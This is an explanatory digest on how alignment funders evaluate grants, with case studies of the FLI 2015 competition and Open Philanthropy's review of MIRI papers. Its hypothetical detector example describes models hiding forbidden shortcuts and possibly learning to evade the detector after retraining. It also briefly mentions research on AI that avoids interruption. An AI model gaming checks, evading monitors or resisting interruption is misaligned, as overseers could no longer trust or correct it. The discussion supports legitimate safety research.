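# How funders evaluate the impact of alignment research grants

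## What a funder must show to say a safety grant worked

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. It is part of AI safety research, which covers any work to prevent serious harm from AI, such as testing models for dangerous abilities. AI companies employ many safety researchers, but researchers at universities and nonprofits rely heavily on grants. Funders want to know whether their earlier grants achieved anything.

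Foundations and donor funds supply most of the known grant money. The largest by far is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, which draws mainly on the wealth of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. The figures below come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) as it stood on 1 November 2026. Manifund, one of the smaller funders, keeps this digest for applicants and donors. "Est." marks an estimate, and "plan" marks a funder's own target or forecast.

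| Funder | What it is | Given in 2025 | Expected for 2026 | Staff on AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Foundation, formerly Open Philanthropy | $409m (public grants only) | $1bn (plan) | 75 (est.) |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250m (est.) | 3 (publicly named) |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to large donors | $60m | $200m (plan) | 18 (est.) |
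| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | $30m | $100m (plan) | 11 (est.) |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund run from the UK and Sweden | not published | $100m (plan) | 12 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz | $35m | $64m | 10 |
| Lightcone Commons | Shared grant rounds for several donors, new in 2026 | $0 | $45m (plan) | 2 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | $15m (est.) | $40m (private communication) | 1 (est.) |
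| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10m | $20m (est.) | 2 (est.) |
| Manifund | Platform where "regrantors" award grants from budgets of their own | $6m | $8m (est.) | 2 (est.) |
| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2m | $4m (est.) | 1 |

The rows add up to roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, though these totals count some money twice where one funder gives through another. Governments and companies also contribute. For instance, the UK's Alignment Project has over £27 million and counts AI companies among its backers, and the chipmaker Nvidia has promised UK researchers computing power that it values at $250 million over five years.

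A funder's spending total depends on how broadly the field is defined. Coefficient Giving spent $157 million on technical AI safety research in 2025, up from $46 million the year before, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Including security and fieldbuilding (such as training and events) raises the 2025 figure to $351 million, according to its September 2026 post *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The $409 million in the table is the sum of two public grant lists with a still broader scope. In the September post, Coefficient Giving concedes that dollars are only a proxy for what it is after and names staff time as the main limit on its work. Its 2026 plan comes to about $13 million per AI safety staff member, and any review of old grants would take up the same staff's time.

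### From a grant to lower risk

Professional evaluators separate the judgement before a grant from the judgement after it. OECD/IsDB's *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (2024) defines an appraisal as an assessment of an activity's relevance, feasibility and likely sustainability before anyone decides to fund it. The UK Government's *Magenta Book* (2026), the civil service manual on evaluation, lists the questions to ask afterwards: did it work, by how much, at what cost, and did the changes last? A careful appraisal shows that a grant was a reasonable decision, but it cannot show that the grant worked.

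A safety grant's outputs are what it produced, such as papers, code or trained people. Its outcomes are what changed as a result, and its impact is how far those changes reduced the risk of serious harm. A theory of change is the stated series of steps by which a project is expected to get from its outputs to lower risk, along with the assumptions each step depends on.

Suppose a foundation gives two university researchers $100,000 to build a detector, a program that reads an AI model's work on a task and flags forbidden shortcuts that the model took and hid. After a year, they publish a paper and release the code. The evidence about this output is good because a reviewer can rerun the code and check that the detector finds, say, 60 of 100 planted shortcuts where an older tool found 30. Outputs, as OECD/IsDB put it, are within the control of the team that does the work, so the researchers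 can fairly take credit for the detector.

A funder will find it harder to learn whether a company that trains frontier models (the most capable ones) then uses the detector. The best evidence would be a public safety report in which the company names the method. Citations are weaker evidence, since academics cite plenty of work that nobody applies. Companies keep much of their engineering confidential, so real use may leave no public trace, and the funder then depends on what employees will tell an outsider. Even if an engineer read the paper, they may already have had the same idea. The researchers may know more, but they have a reason to overstate how much the detector is used because they hope for a second grant.

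Suppose the company does use the detector. It flags 4% of the new model's tasks, and the engineers retrain the model until the rate drops to 1%. That drop is measured but ambiguous, because the model may have stopped taking shortcuts or may have learned to hide them from this detector. To find out which, someone would need access to the model to test it with tools that weren't used in the retraining.

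Nobody can measure whether the company's use of the detector lowers the chance of catastrophe. Under the UK Government manual, evaluators should establish impact by rigorous comparison over time, between groups or against rival explanations, but they cannot observe what would have happened if the company had gone without the detector. The funder must therefore rely on expert argument about whether concealed shortcuts are an early form of something dangerous, and whether a tool that catches them in today's models will still do so in much stronger ones.

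Publication counts are the easiest evidence to collect, but they change the estimate of a grant's impact least. Suppose the foundation had roughly estimated an 80% chance that the paper would be sound, a 25% chance that a company would then use the detector, and a 50% chance that this use would make a real difference. Multiplying these gives the project a 10% chance of mattering. Learning that the paper is sound raises that chance to only 12.5%, while learning that a company uses the detector raises it to 50%.

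### What would have happened anyway

Even if a funder proves that a project was beneficial, most of the benefit might have occurred without the grant. A grant's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) expresses this as the value of the world with a given agent minus its value without that agent.

Suppose the finished detector is worth 100 units of whatever the foundation cares about, and the researchers had a 60% chance of finding the $100,000 elsewhere. The expected value without the foundation's grant was 60 units, so the grant's counterfactual impact is 40 units. The foundation therefore paid $2,500 per unit, not the $1,000 obtained by dividing the grant by the detector's full value. But there is also a 60% chance that the grant freed $100,000 for another funder's next-best project. If that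 project is worth 50 units, this adds 0.6 × 50 = 30 units, raising the grant's impact to 70.

Nobody can observe the 60%, so it remains a judgement, but a funder can inform it by asking which other applications the researchers had pending or by looking up what became of applicants it turned down. A grant can also have an impact by changing how or when work happens, even if the work would have happened without it. OECD/IsDB use the word additionality for the ways an activity can exceed what would have happened otherwise, including a larger scale, higher quality and an earlier date. A grant that only brought the detector forward by six months has an impact if those six months matter.

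Now change the example. No one else will pay, and two funders put in $50,000 each, neither sum being enough alone. Take away either funder and the detector never exists, so each has a counterfactual impact of 100 units. Together they can claim 200 for a project worth 100. The Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory, removes the excess. It takes every order in which the parties could have joined, notes what each adds on arrival, and averages:

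| Order of joining | Added by funder A | Added by funder B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0 | 100 |
| B, then A | 100 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 50 | 50 |

Giving every funder full credit can also distort choices. In one of Sempere's cases, two donors with $1,000 each can jointly fund a project worth 15 units or separately fund two projects worth 10 each. A donor who counts full credit prefers the joint project, 15 units against 10, even though the separate projects produce 20 in total. Shapley values credit each donor with 7.5 units for the joint project and 10 for a separate one, so both choose the separate projects. The opposite error occurs when either of two funders would have paid the full cost alone. Each then has a counterfactual impact of zero, while the Shapley value still gives each half the credit.

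Sempere acknowledges that the method has a weakness, because the shares depend on how the parties are counted. In his example of a charity that sends vaccination reminders, the charity's cost per vaccination is $0.40 if the government counts as one party and $2.20 if it counts as ten necessary agencies, even though the vaccinations are the same. The detector also needed its two researchers and the company's engineers, and each extra party counted shrinks the funders' share.

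Sempere nonetheless wants donors to choose their grants by Shapley value. That seems wrong for a single decision when the other funder has already made its choice. If one funder has irrevocably committed its $50,000, the other can bring about the full 100 units by adding the rest, and should decide on that basis. Because Shapley values add up to the total, they are more useful afterwards, when several funders report on the same work, as often happens. The research organisation FAR.AI secured over $30 million in commitments during 2025, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the principal supporters. If each claimed all of FAR.AI's results, a reader who added up their reports would count the same research three times.

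The joint project also shows why cost per unit can mislead, since none of the benefit arrives until the second $50,000 is spent. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, raise a general objection of this kind to effective altruism, the movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good. They argue that its methods for assessing charities make an assumption about the size of benefits that is false in many contexts.

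### Hits-based giving

Many safety funders expect most of their grants to achieve little. They practice hits-based giving, which means funding many risky projects and expecting a few large successes to justify the rest. Karnofsky (2016) set out this policy for Open Philanthropy, which he then led, in *Hits-based giving*, and was open to funding work with a more than 90% chance of failure. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* illustrates the current version by comparing two hypothetical $1 million grants. One is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths. The other has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. Both prevent 500 deaths in expectation, so the funder regards them as equally promising.

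A raw success rate would rank safe grants far above risky ones, even when both save the same expected number of lives. Ten safe grants all succeed, while ten risky grants produce one success on average. Luck also makes it hard to compare funders who make risky grants. If each grant has a 10% chance of success, a funder who makes ten has a 35% chance of no successes (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times) and a 65% chance of at least one. A worse funder, whose grants each have a 5% chance, still has a 40% chance of at least one. A single celebrated success therefore gives an outsider little evidence about which kind of funder made the grant.

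A bad funder can use the same arithmetic to excuse any run of failures as a result of ambition. Coefficient Giving partly guards against this by declining projects for which it cannot say what success would look like, and by having its grant investigators forecast the odds of success and track those forecasts. It also suspects that its estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and treats this as a practical reason to lean towards safer grants. It lists grants that have not yet achieved their goals, including gene-drive research against malaria, which has advanced the science but not yet saved lives.

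### Why the payoff is hard to observe

When most of the value comes from a few hits, a funder needs to recognise a hit and judge its size. In other fields this is feasible, if slow. Open Philanthropy first backed David Baker's protein-design laboratory in 2017, and Baker shared a Nobel Prize in 2024. Coefficient Giving describes three successes at length: this laboratory, a campaign for more housing and a campaign against caged hens. Outsiders can check for the tools, laws and company pledges that resulted. None of the three is an AI safety grant. The list of achievements in the Coefficient Giving letter includes an impact for global health, more than 100,000 lives saved, but only an outcome so far for AI safety, early support for researchers and organisations that went on to do important work.

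It is hard to show that a safety grant worked, partly because much alignment research concerns systems more capable than any that exist when the grant ends, and partly because success means something doesn't happen. Suppose a body of research cuts the chance of an AI catastrophe over ten years from 10% to 9%, which would be an enormous achievement. The chance of a decade without a catastrophe rises from 90% to 91%, so an observer who sees ten years without one learns almost nothing about whether the research helped.

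People may disagree even about whether a grant's effect was good or bad. A detector that works may give a company the confidence to release a model it would otherwise have held back, and a method that makes models more obedient also makes them more useful, which may speed up their development. Wide adoption would then look like success at every observable step, whether the final effect was good or bad. In 2026, according to Manifund, the operators of the Survival and Flourishing Fund invited nine outside participants to give a positive, negative or abstaining opinion on 30 to 35 proposed grants where the balance of good and harm was "in live debate". The panel's opinions are not binding.

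## The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants and the review of them in 2017

In January 2015 Elon Musk promised $10 million to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), then an all-volunteer nonprofit in Boston, for research on keeping AI beneficial. FLI put about $6 million of it into an open competition for researchers. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, and in April 2017 it published an assessment of the impact of its contribution. The assessment was an early attempt by a safety funder to separate its own effect from that of a larger programme.

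### The competition

The Future of Life Institute's call for proposals, *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), limited the competition to research on making AI more robust or beneficial, rather than more capable. FLI planned to rate proposals by their expected positive impact per dollar. It also wanted research that conventional funders would generally turn down, so that its grants would fund work that would otherwise not be done. A research group could ask for roughly $100,000 to $500,000 over up to three years, and a new policy research centre could ask for up to $1.5 million.

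Applicants for project grants first sent a summary of 300 to 500 words, a draft budget and a CV. *AI grant results*, by FLI's president, Tegmark (2015), reports that about 300 teams applied for a total of about $100 million. Reviewers invited roughly the strongest quarter to submit full proposals of up to 15 pages (20 for a centre). Outside experts reviewed these proposals in confidence, and a panel of scientists ranked them and could adjust their budgets.

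The Future of Life Institute announced 37 grant winners in July 2015. Its *$11M AI safety research program launched* lists among the winners three projects on how AI systems could learn what people want by observing them, and a study of human control over autonomous weapons. The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to a policy research centre led by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Four grants of $69,000 to $180,000 paid for conferences and education.

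Open Philanthropy gave money because it expected more good proposals than Musk's $6 million could fund. Howie Lempel, its programme officer, read the first-round applications with Dario Amodei, then one of its technical advisers and now chief executive of Anthropic. Around May, Open Philanthropy told FLI to expect at least $1 million. It sent representatives to the panel's final meeting in June and settled on a sum that would cover every proposal the panel had rated among the strongest.

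GiveWell, the charity evaluator that then housed Open Philanthropy, gives the reasons in *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). The page also describes an awkward relationship in which FLI was a partner in choosing projects while also raising money from Open Philanthropy. FLI passed on an estimate of how many first-round proposals were of high quality, but when Open Philanthropy read the proposals, it found significantly fewer very strong ones than the estimate had implied.

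### What Open Philanthropy asked in 2017

Lempel and Daniel Dewey supplied most of the judgements in Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017). Both had worked on the process they were judging, and Dewey had helped FLI run the competition before he joined Open Philanthropy. FLI staff read the assessment before publication. The reviewers asked whether Open Philanthropy had taken part in the way it had hoped, whether the competition had done the expected good, which projects would not have been funded without Open Philanthropy, and what they had learned.

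The reviewers were fairly satisfied with Open Philanthropy's part in the process. For instance, Lempel had helped design the budgets of about ten projects, and the reviewers thought some value would have been lost without his help. Lempel believed the benefits of taking part justified the money, but was less confident that they justified the substantial time he had spent.

The reviewers sorted most of the projects into groups, mostly without naming them, to avoid harming anyone's reputation unfairly:

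| Group | Projects | Reviewers' judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the growth of the field | 4 | Particularly likely to be beneficial |
| Other promising projects | 9 | Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself; unlikely to have happened without the competition |
| Policy and strategy | 6 | Somewhat likely that at least some would have happened anyway; Open Philanthropy would probably not have funded them |
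| People and organisations in effective altruism | 8 | Somewhat likely to have pursued similar projects anyway |
| Center for Applied Rationality and its summer programme | 2 | Likely to be valuable; Open Philanthropy later funded both |

The groups cover at most 29 of the 37 projects, and the reviewers had low confidence in many of their judgements because they had not evaluated the projects in depth. Still, the sorting is more useful than a success rate because it reflects both how good a project was and whether it needed the grant competition.

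The reviewers also looked for effects beyond the projects. The US National Science Foundation had issued a call for proposals with language similar to FLI's, after Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the 37 winners, argued for it. An official there had contacted Russell partly because of an open letter that FLI published before the competition. The reviewers did not know whether the competition had also played a part. They suspected that it was linked to a US defence research programme on explainable AI, but had no specific evidence. If the competition influenced either agency, that could matter more than any single project, but the evidence for such influence is much weaker.

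### The 43 papers and 87 workshops

FLI credited its grantees with 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops by the end of 2016. Open Philanthropy quoted these numbers only as a rough indication of how many researchers had encountered safety ideas. It gave them little weight because the grant competition would have gone ahead on Musk's money alone, so Open Philanthropy's funding probably had little effect on the totals.

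The numbers are also weaker evidence than they appear. The Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* counts workshops that grantees "organized and/or participated in", but only 15 of those workshops received money from the grants. The headline publication figure is for peer-reviewed papers, but the report's list includes a working paper, a technical report and preprints. Only about half of the 37 recipients have a paper on the list.

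Some of the listed papers also came out so soon after the grants began that the researchers had probably done much of the work without the money. The Future of Life Institute's *Grants Timeline* (2015) gives the start date as 1 September 2015. One paper was for a workshop held in 2015, and another appeared at a conference that opened on 18 January 2016.

### Eight projects below the line

A marginal grant is one that a funder would not have made with slightly less money. A donor who adds to an existing fund learns most about its own effect from the marginal grants, because the fund would have paid for the strongest proposals anyway. Open Philanthropy worked out that about eight of the 37 projects had been below the line for funding when it decided to contribute. It judged from their first-year reports that six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected.

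Open Philanthropy paid about $148,000 for each of the eight projects if all of them depended on its money. But the reviewers pointed out that FLI might have funded some of them anyway by shrinking other grants. This is quite plausible, since the panel could adjust budgets and FLI had already chosen to lower the average grant to fund more projects. Open Philanthropy supplied about a sixth of the total, so in the extreme case, FLI would have funded the same 37 projects without that money, with a sixth less for each. Open Philanthropy would then only have made every grant slightly larger, and the progress of the eight projects would be little evidence of what its money achieved.

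Musk's conditions could have made Open Philanthropy's contribution more valuable than its size suggests. FLI had to pay out Musk's money evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. According to GiveWell, FLI would therefore have struggled to spend it all if it funded any projects lasting only one or two years. Open Philanthropy's money eased that problem, so it may have allowed FLI to use more of Musk's.

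Some of the eight teams might also have found money elsewhere. In 2015 Open Philanthropy thought this fairly likely for some of the winners, but the 2017 assessment includes no estimate for the eight. Open Philanthropy could have based one on what happened to the losing finalists. About 75 of the 300 applicants were finalists, and Open Philanthropy had seen the proposals of the nearly 40 who lost. The fairest comparison would be between the eight and the finalists ranked just below them. The groups would be too small for a statistical test, but if most of the losers had done their projects anyway, the case for funding the eight would be much weaker.

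The finding that six of the eight marginal projects went fairly well is weak for other reasons too. Grantees on multi-year projects wrote their first-year reports while later payments were still due, so they had a reason to sound positive. The assessment does not define "fairly well", and it gives no comparable figure for the other 29 projects, so a reader cannot tell whether the marginal projects did worse than the rest.

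### Amodei's eleven proposals

Open Philanthropy also traced its influence through Amodei, who sat on the review panel. He argued for 11 proposals to enter the second round, and 10 did. Of those 10, the panel funded four and rejected four, and the other two either lost or withdrew. Open Philanthropy had the impression, but was not certain, that none of the 10 would have advanced without him. It therefore thought it reasonable to attribute the four grants largely to its own involvement, and took them as a sign that Amodei had been a useful panel member.

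Roughly half of the finalists succeeded, with 37 grants awarded among about 75 proposals. The proposals Amodei rescued did about as well, at four out of 10, or four out of eight if two withdrew. This suggests that they were about as good as a typical finalist's, though 10 cases are too few to show much. The later round was also not a fully independent test of his judgement, because Open Philanthropy had representatives at the final meeting and was about to contribute over $1 million.

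A larger problem is that the four grants used money that could have gone to other finalists. Amodei's effect on the competition was therefore to replace some projects with others, and the value of that effect is the difference in quality between them, which Open Philanthropy did not estimate. It also did not say whether the four were among the eight marginal projects, so adding four and eight to get 12 could count some projects twice.

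### Relabelled research

The experience left Open Philanthropy somewhat more worried about relabelling, in which researchers apply the label "safety research" to work they would have done anyway. It gave no examples and did not estimate how common relabelling was.

Relabelling is hard to catch because a relabelled project tends to look like a success. The research is already under way, so the team publishes quickly and can send the funder a good first-year report, even though the grant's counterfactual impact may be close to zero. Any relabelling in the 2015 competition would therefore have inflated both the paper count and the number of marginal projects that seemed to go well.

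Many of the projects ran for three years on an average of about $60,000 a year, which Open Philanthropy noted was less than it would expect a single graduate student to cost. A team with so small a grant probably has other money for closely related work. But FLI had itself pushed budgets down. GiveWell quotes an email in which FLI told applicants to expect a much higher success rate for $250,000 projects than for $500,000 ones, and a significantly higher rate again for $100,000 ones. Some strong teams from leading institutions withdrew between the rounds, and Open Philanthropy thought the pressure on budgets might have contributed.

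The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had already asked for some of the information needed to detect relabelling. It required applicants to explain in their full proposals how the project fitted into their present research, and to list all current and pending funding. It also encouraged them to state what they would produce each year. A funder could compare these answers with the applicant's recent papers and ask which parts of the project are new. It could also ask what the team would do without the grant, and agree with the team in advance on a result that would count as progress on a specific safety problem.

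After the grant, the funder could check whether the papers address that problem or only mention it in the introduction. It could also check whether they list other funders for the same work. As with the eight marginal projects, the best check would be to see whether rejected applicants did their research anyway.

A strict test for new work would also exclude some good researchers. André Platzer, one of the winners, proposed to extend KeYmaera, his existing tool for verifying the safety of computer-controlled physical systems such as aircraft, to systems that use AI. His earlier work made him better qualified for the project. In such a case, a funder needs to know whether the grant pays for the extension or for work on the tool that would have continued anyway.

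Funders also have a reason to tolerate some relabelling. Open Philanthropy gave the money mainly to help the field grow, and it hoped the competition would make safety research seem more legitimate to academics. A professor who starts by adopting the label may later work on the problem. But a funder who relies on this argument should check whether researchers later changed direction, and the 2017 assessment came too early to show this.

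### What became of the projects

The assessment appeared 19 months into grants that ran for up to three years. The longer grants ended in August 2018, and neither FLI nor Open Philanthropy appears to have published a final review. FLI's *2017 Annual Report* (2018) reports another 33 papers and 118 conferences and workshops for that year. Public records differ slightly on the size of the programme. FLI's 2016 report lists $7.1 million going to 37 teams, while its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, a later page that marks the programme as completed, lists $6.5 million going to 37 researchers. FLI's *Grantmaking work* lists 34 grants.

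The results of a few projects are easier to follow. AI Impacts, which studies when advanced AI might arrive, received $49,310. Together with $8,700 from another funder, this was enough to pay a part-time researcher until September 2016, according to its founder, Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*. Bostrom's grant supported a paper on AI systems that do not learn to avoid interruption. One of its two authors worked at Google DeepMind, which suggests some interest from the company but does not show that it used the method. A team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute produced six of the papers on FLI's 2016 list, and Open Philanthropy had outside experts examine the institute's research much more closely.

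Russell went on to lead the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which Open Philanthropy helped establish with a separate grant. This is probably the most visible later development involving a 2015 winner. But Russell was already a prominent AI researcher with an interest in safety, so he might well have founded the centre without FLI's money.

FLI had planned to spend the remaining $4 million of Musk's gift on the areas that proved most promising. It limited its next competition to the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across all cognitive tasks), explaining that near-term safety research was now more firmly established. FLI did not tie this judgement about the whole field to the results of particular projects. In this round, 181 teams asked for $47 million and FLI awarded $2 million, according to its *2018 Annual Report* (2019).

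Open Philanthropy also continued to support FLI. It gave $100,000 in general support after the competition, another $100,000 mainly to help run a further call for technical proposals, and $250,000 over two years in June 2018, according to the online database Longterm Wiki. These grants show that Open Philanthropy still had confidence in FLI as an organisation, but they are not evidence that the 37 projects succeeded.

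## The expert review of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's papers, 2016–2017

In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered a grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that did mathematical research on AI safety. It asked experts to read MIRI's research and published its conclusions along with many of the reviews. By contrast, it later judged the marginal projects in the FLI competition from the grantees' own reports.

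### What MIRI worked on

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and for several years mainly publicised the problem of AI safety. In 2013 it changed its name and turned to technical research. Its main programme, Agent Foundations, sought a theory of how an ideal reasoner should form beliefs and make decisions. According to the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, such a theory would help people design AI agents that behave as intended even in situations their programmers never imagined.

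Much of the programme dealt with logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that a reasoner could work out in principle but has no time to compute. A reviewer quoted in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) gives as an example the claim that the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of pi is 7. Traditional probability theory gives this claim a probability of either 0 or 1 because the digit is fixed, but a sensible person who hasn't computed it would say about 1/10. MIRI wanted rules for assigning such probabilities, including to claims about what a computer program will do.

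MIRI also studied reflection, or how a system can reason about systems like itself. Suppose a program may replace itself with a new version only after proving that the new version is safe. If the new version also relies on proofs, the old one has to establish that those proofs are reliable. But Gödel's incompleteness theorems show that a consistent formal system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot fully verify a successor that reasons in the same way. One MIRI paper implemented a partial solution in which a program can verify a successor that can verify its own successor, and so on for a fixed number of steps.

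Few people could fully judge MIRI's papers. MIRI worked outside universities, and its questions often fell between academic subfields. Reviewers needed enough mathematics to assess the proofs, and a considered view of how advanced AI might go wrong to decide whether the proofs mattered. The mathematics could be very specialised. The outside reviewer of the reflection paper estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately, and both advisers whose reviews of the paper are public called themselves poorly qualified to judge its technical merit.

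### How the review worked

MIRI chose five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had asked it to favour work by newer staff, both to learn what an additional researcher would contribute and to avoid older work that might have involved Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's advisers. The sample was therefore better suited to deciding whether MIRI should expand than to judging its whole record.

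Open Philanthropy had two of its four technical advisers (Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) read each of the four papers available in writing. It also recruited eight outside reviewers, seven of them computer science professors and one a graduate student. It asked the outside reviewers questions they could answer without a view on AI risk, such as whether the arguments were sound, whether the results were new and how hard the results would be to reproduce. It asked its advisers how far the papers advanced MIRI's own programme and whether more such work would reduce the risk from AI.

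Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the programme, partly through many conversations with MIRI staff. Dewey, the advisers and two senior colleagues then met for a day to discuss their impressions.

Before the papers went out, Open Philanthropy asked MIRI to predict the verdicts. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, reproduces the predictions. Nate Soares, who was then MIRI's executive director, gave each paper a probability of a "good", "meh" or "bad" reception:

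| Result | Topic | Outside reviews | Soares's chance of "good" from outsiders | Reception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" | Reflection | 1 | 10% | Technically impressive |
| "Optimal Predictors" (draft) | Logical uncertainty | 2 | 25% | Very mixed |
| "Inductive Coherence" | Logical uncertainty | 2 | 20% | Clear or defensible, but not very interesting |
| "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" | Logical uncertainty | 2 | 8% | Adds little; gaps in the proofs |
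| Logical induction (not yet written up) | Logical uncertainty | 0 | no forecast | Presented only to Dewey and Christiano |

The table includes seven outside reviews, although there were eight outside reviewers. It also shows that no outsider reviewed logical induction, a result MIRI thought more impressive than its older work. When Open Philanthropy was recruiting reviewers, it was keeping the result confidential at MIRI's request.

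### Relevance to AI risk

The advisers generally did not think that solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial for reducing the risk from AI. Some thought solutions would help but would be hard to find. The advisers agreed strongly that the research was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Companies have since built their most capable systems with deep learning, which is so far consistent with the scenario in which the advisers expected the research to help least.

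One adviser's review of "Inductive Coherence" illustrates the disagreement. The paper proves that a certain method will eventually assign probabilities that respect the logical relations between claims. The adviser objected that a real system has to act within a limited time, when the proof still allows it to be confidently wrong. The adviser preferred research on flaws in existing systems, such as one popular learning algorithm's known tendency to overestimate how well things will go. Soares agreed that such research was worthwhile but expected other researchers to do it anyway, so he thought MIRI would add more by working on problems they neglected. This argument about counterfactual impact is reasonable, but it supports MIRI's work only if the neglected problems matter.

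The advisers also disagreed. One rated the reflection paper about as promising as other safety research, including proposals to the FLI competition, and another rated it less promising than usual. Some thought versions of MIRI's research could have significant value if someone pursued them effectively. Christiano, who had thought about these topics the longest, tended to be the most optimistic. Open Philanthropy therefore described its low opinion of the programme's relevance as particularly tentative.

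### Technical progress

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress. The inside and outside reviewers found the work overall "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with the reflection paper as the notable exception. The advisers' discussion suggested that all the reviewed results together were comparable to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They stressed "unsupervised" because they thought a supervised student would get substantially more done.

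This comparison is easy to misuse. Setting the student's cost against the $1.65 million MIRI spent in 2015 would unfairly favour the student, because the five results were not MIRI's whole output and the selection leaned towards recent hires. The comparison also measures how hard the results were to obtain, which is a poor guide to their value if MIRI's main contribution was to find the right questions.

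Both outside reviewers of "Asymptotic Convergence" were unimpressed, but for incompatible reasons. One thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two, while the other thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write a correct proof. They also disagreed about the existing literature. One listed nine earlier works on learning from delayed feedback and thought MIRI should have used their framework, while the other thought the problem was so new that there was little to build on.

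### A prediction that fits success and failure

According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI predicted that reviewers would probably not be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. If MIRI was right, the unfavourable reviews were weak evidence. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 50% chance that MIRI has made real progress, and expects a reviewer to be unimpressed 80% of the time if it has and 90% of the time if it has not. An unfavourable review would then lower the 50% only to 47%. A favourable review would raise it to 67%, because such a review is twice as likely if the progress is real.

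Soares's detailed forecasts were less sweeping than that summary. He expected a cool reception from outsiders, but he gave a 45% chance that an adviser would rate "Inductive Coherence" as good progress on MIRI's own programme, and a 50% chance for the reflection paper. The advisers' answers to this question could therefore count for or against MIRI. One adviser called the reflection paper a meaningful step forward. In the published reviews of "Inductive Coherence" and "Asymptotic Convergence", advisers concluded that the papers did little to solve the problems they addressed.

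The reviewers' reasons are also more informative than their overall verdicts. An outside reviewer found gaps in the main proof of "Asymptotic Convergence", although Soares had said he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result incorrect. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and a colleague published clarifications. A reviewer can find such gaps without understanding why MIRI cares about the problem. The same reviewer asked why MIRI had not used a simpler standard method. Soares had predicted this kind of objection and replied that the paper contains an example designed to show that the method fails. This exchange supports MIRI's claim that reviewers could miss the point of its work.

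The 100 hours Dewey spent on the programme were probably the best test of MIRI's explanation that reviewers were unimpressed because they lacked time. If that were right, so much study and long conversations with the programme's researchers should have made him more convinced, but he remained sceptical. In 2017 he gave this research, once mature, about a 10% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI. Christiano's relative optimism supports MIRI's explanation, but he had worked with MIRI. Funders will often face this problem in a small field, because the people who know a programme best tend to be those who already found it promising or helped to create it.

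In its public response, MIRI (2016) accepted many of the criticisms but defended the direction of the work. "Inductive Coherence" offered a way to respect logical relations between claims, and "Asymptotic Convergence" a way to learn from patterns in past results. MIRI had found that the simplest methods for doing these two things were incompatible, and trying to reconcile them led it to logical induction. Soares agreed that neither paper was especially compelling alone. If he was right about how they fitted together, reviewers who assessed them one at a time would have missed much of their value.

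Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher at MIRI, had made a broader objection before the reviews. He argued that progress in the field mostly meant stating problems clearly, and that useful solutions would probably look obvious to a reviewer who had not spent years on the problem. This is plausible for some conceptual work, but unimportant work can also look obvious. A funder who accepts the argument therefore needs some other sign of progress, such as other researchers taking up the ideas and using them to solve problems.

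### Why MIRI received $500,000

Open Philanthropy thought it could justify giving MIRI anything from nothing to $1.5 million a year. A grant of $1.5 million a year, probably for two years, would have closed much of MIRI's funding gap and paid for four to six more researchers. Open Philanthropy decided against this mainly because of its doubts about the research. It gave $500,000 for one year, which was about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget and similar to what it expected to give academic groups that were strong but not among the very strongest.

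Open Philanthropy gave this sum partly because the review might be wrong. Few conventional funders would support MIRI's unusual approach, so a grant could make a large difference if the approach had more potential than it seemed to have. MIRI had also begun a second programme, closer to mainstream machine learning, that was too new to review. Open Philanthropy expected the grant to increase the number of people working on AI safety and the variety of their approaches. It also wanted to compensate senior MIRI staff for the considerable time they had spent on the review.

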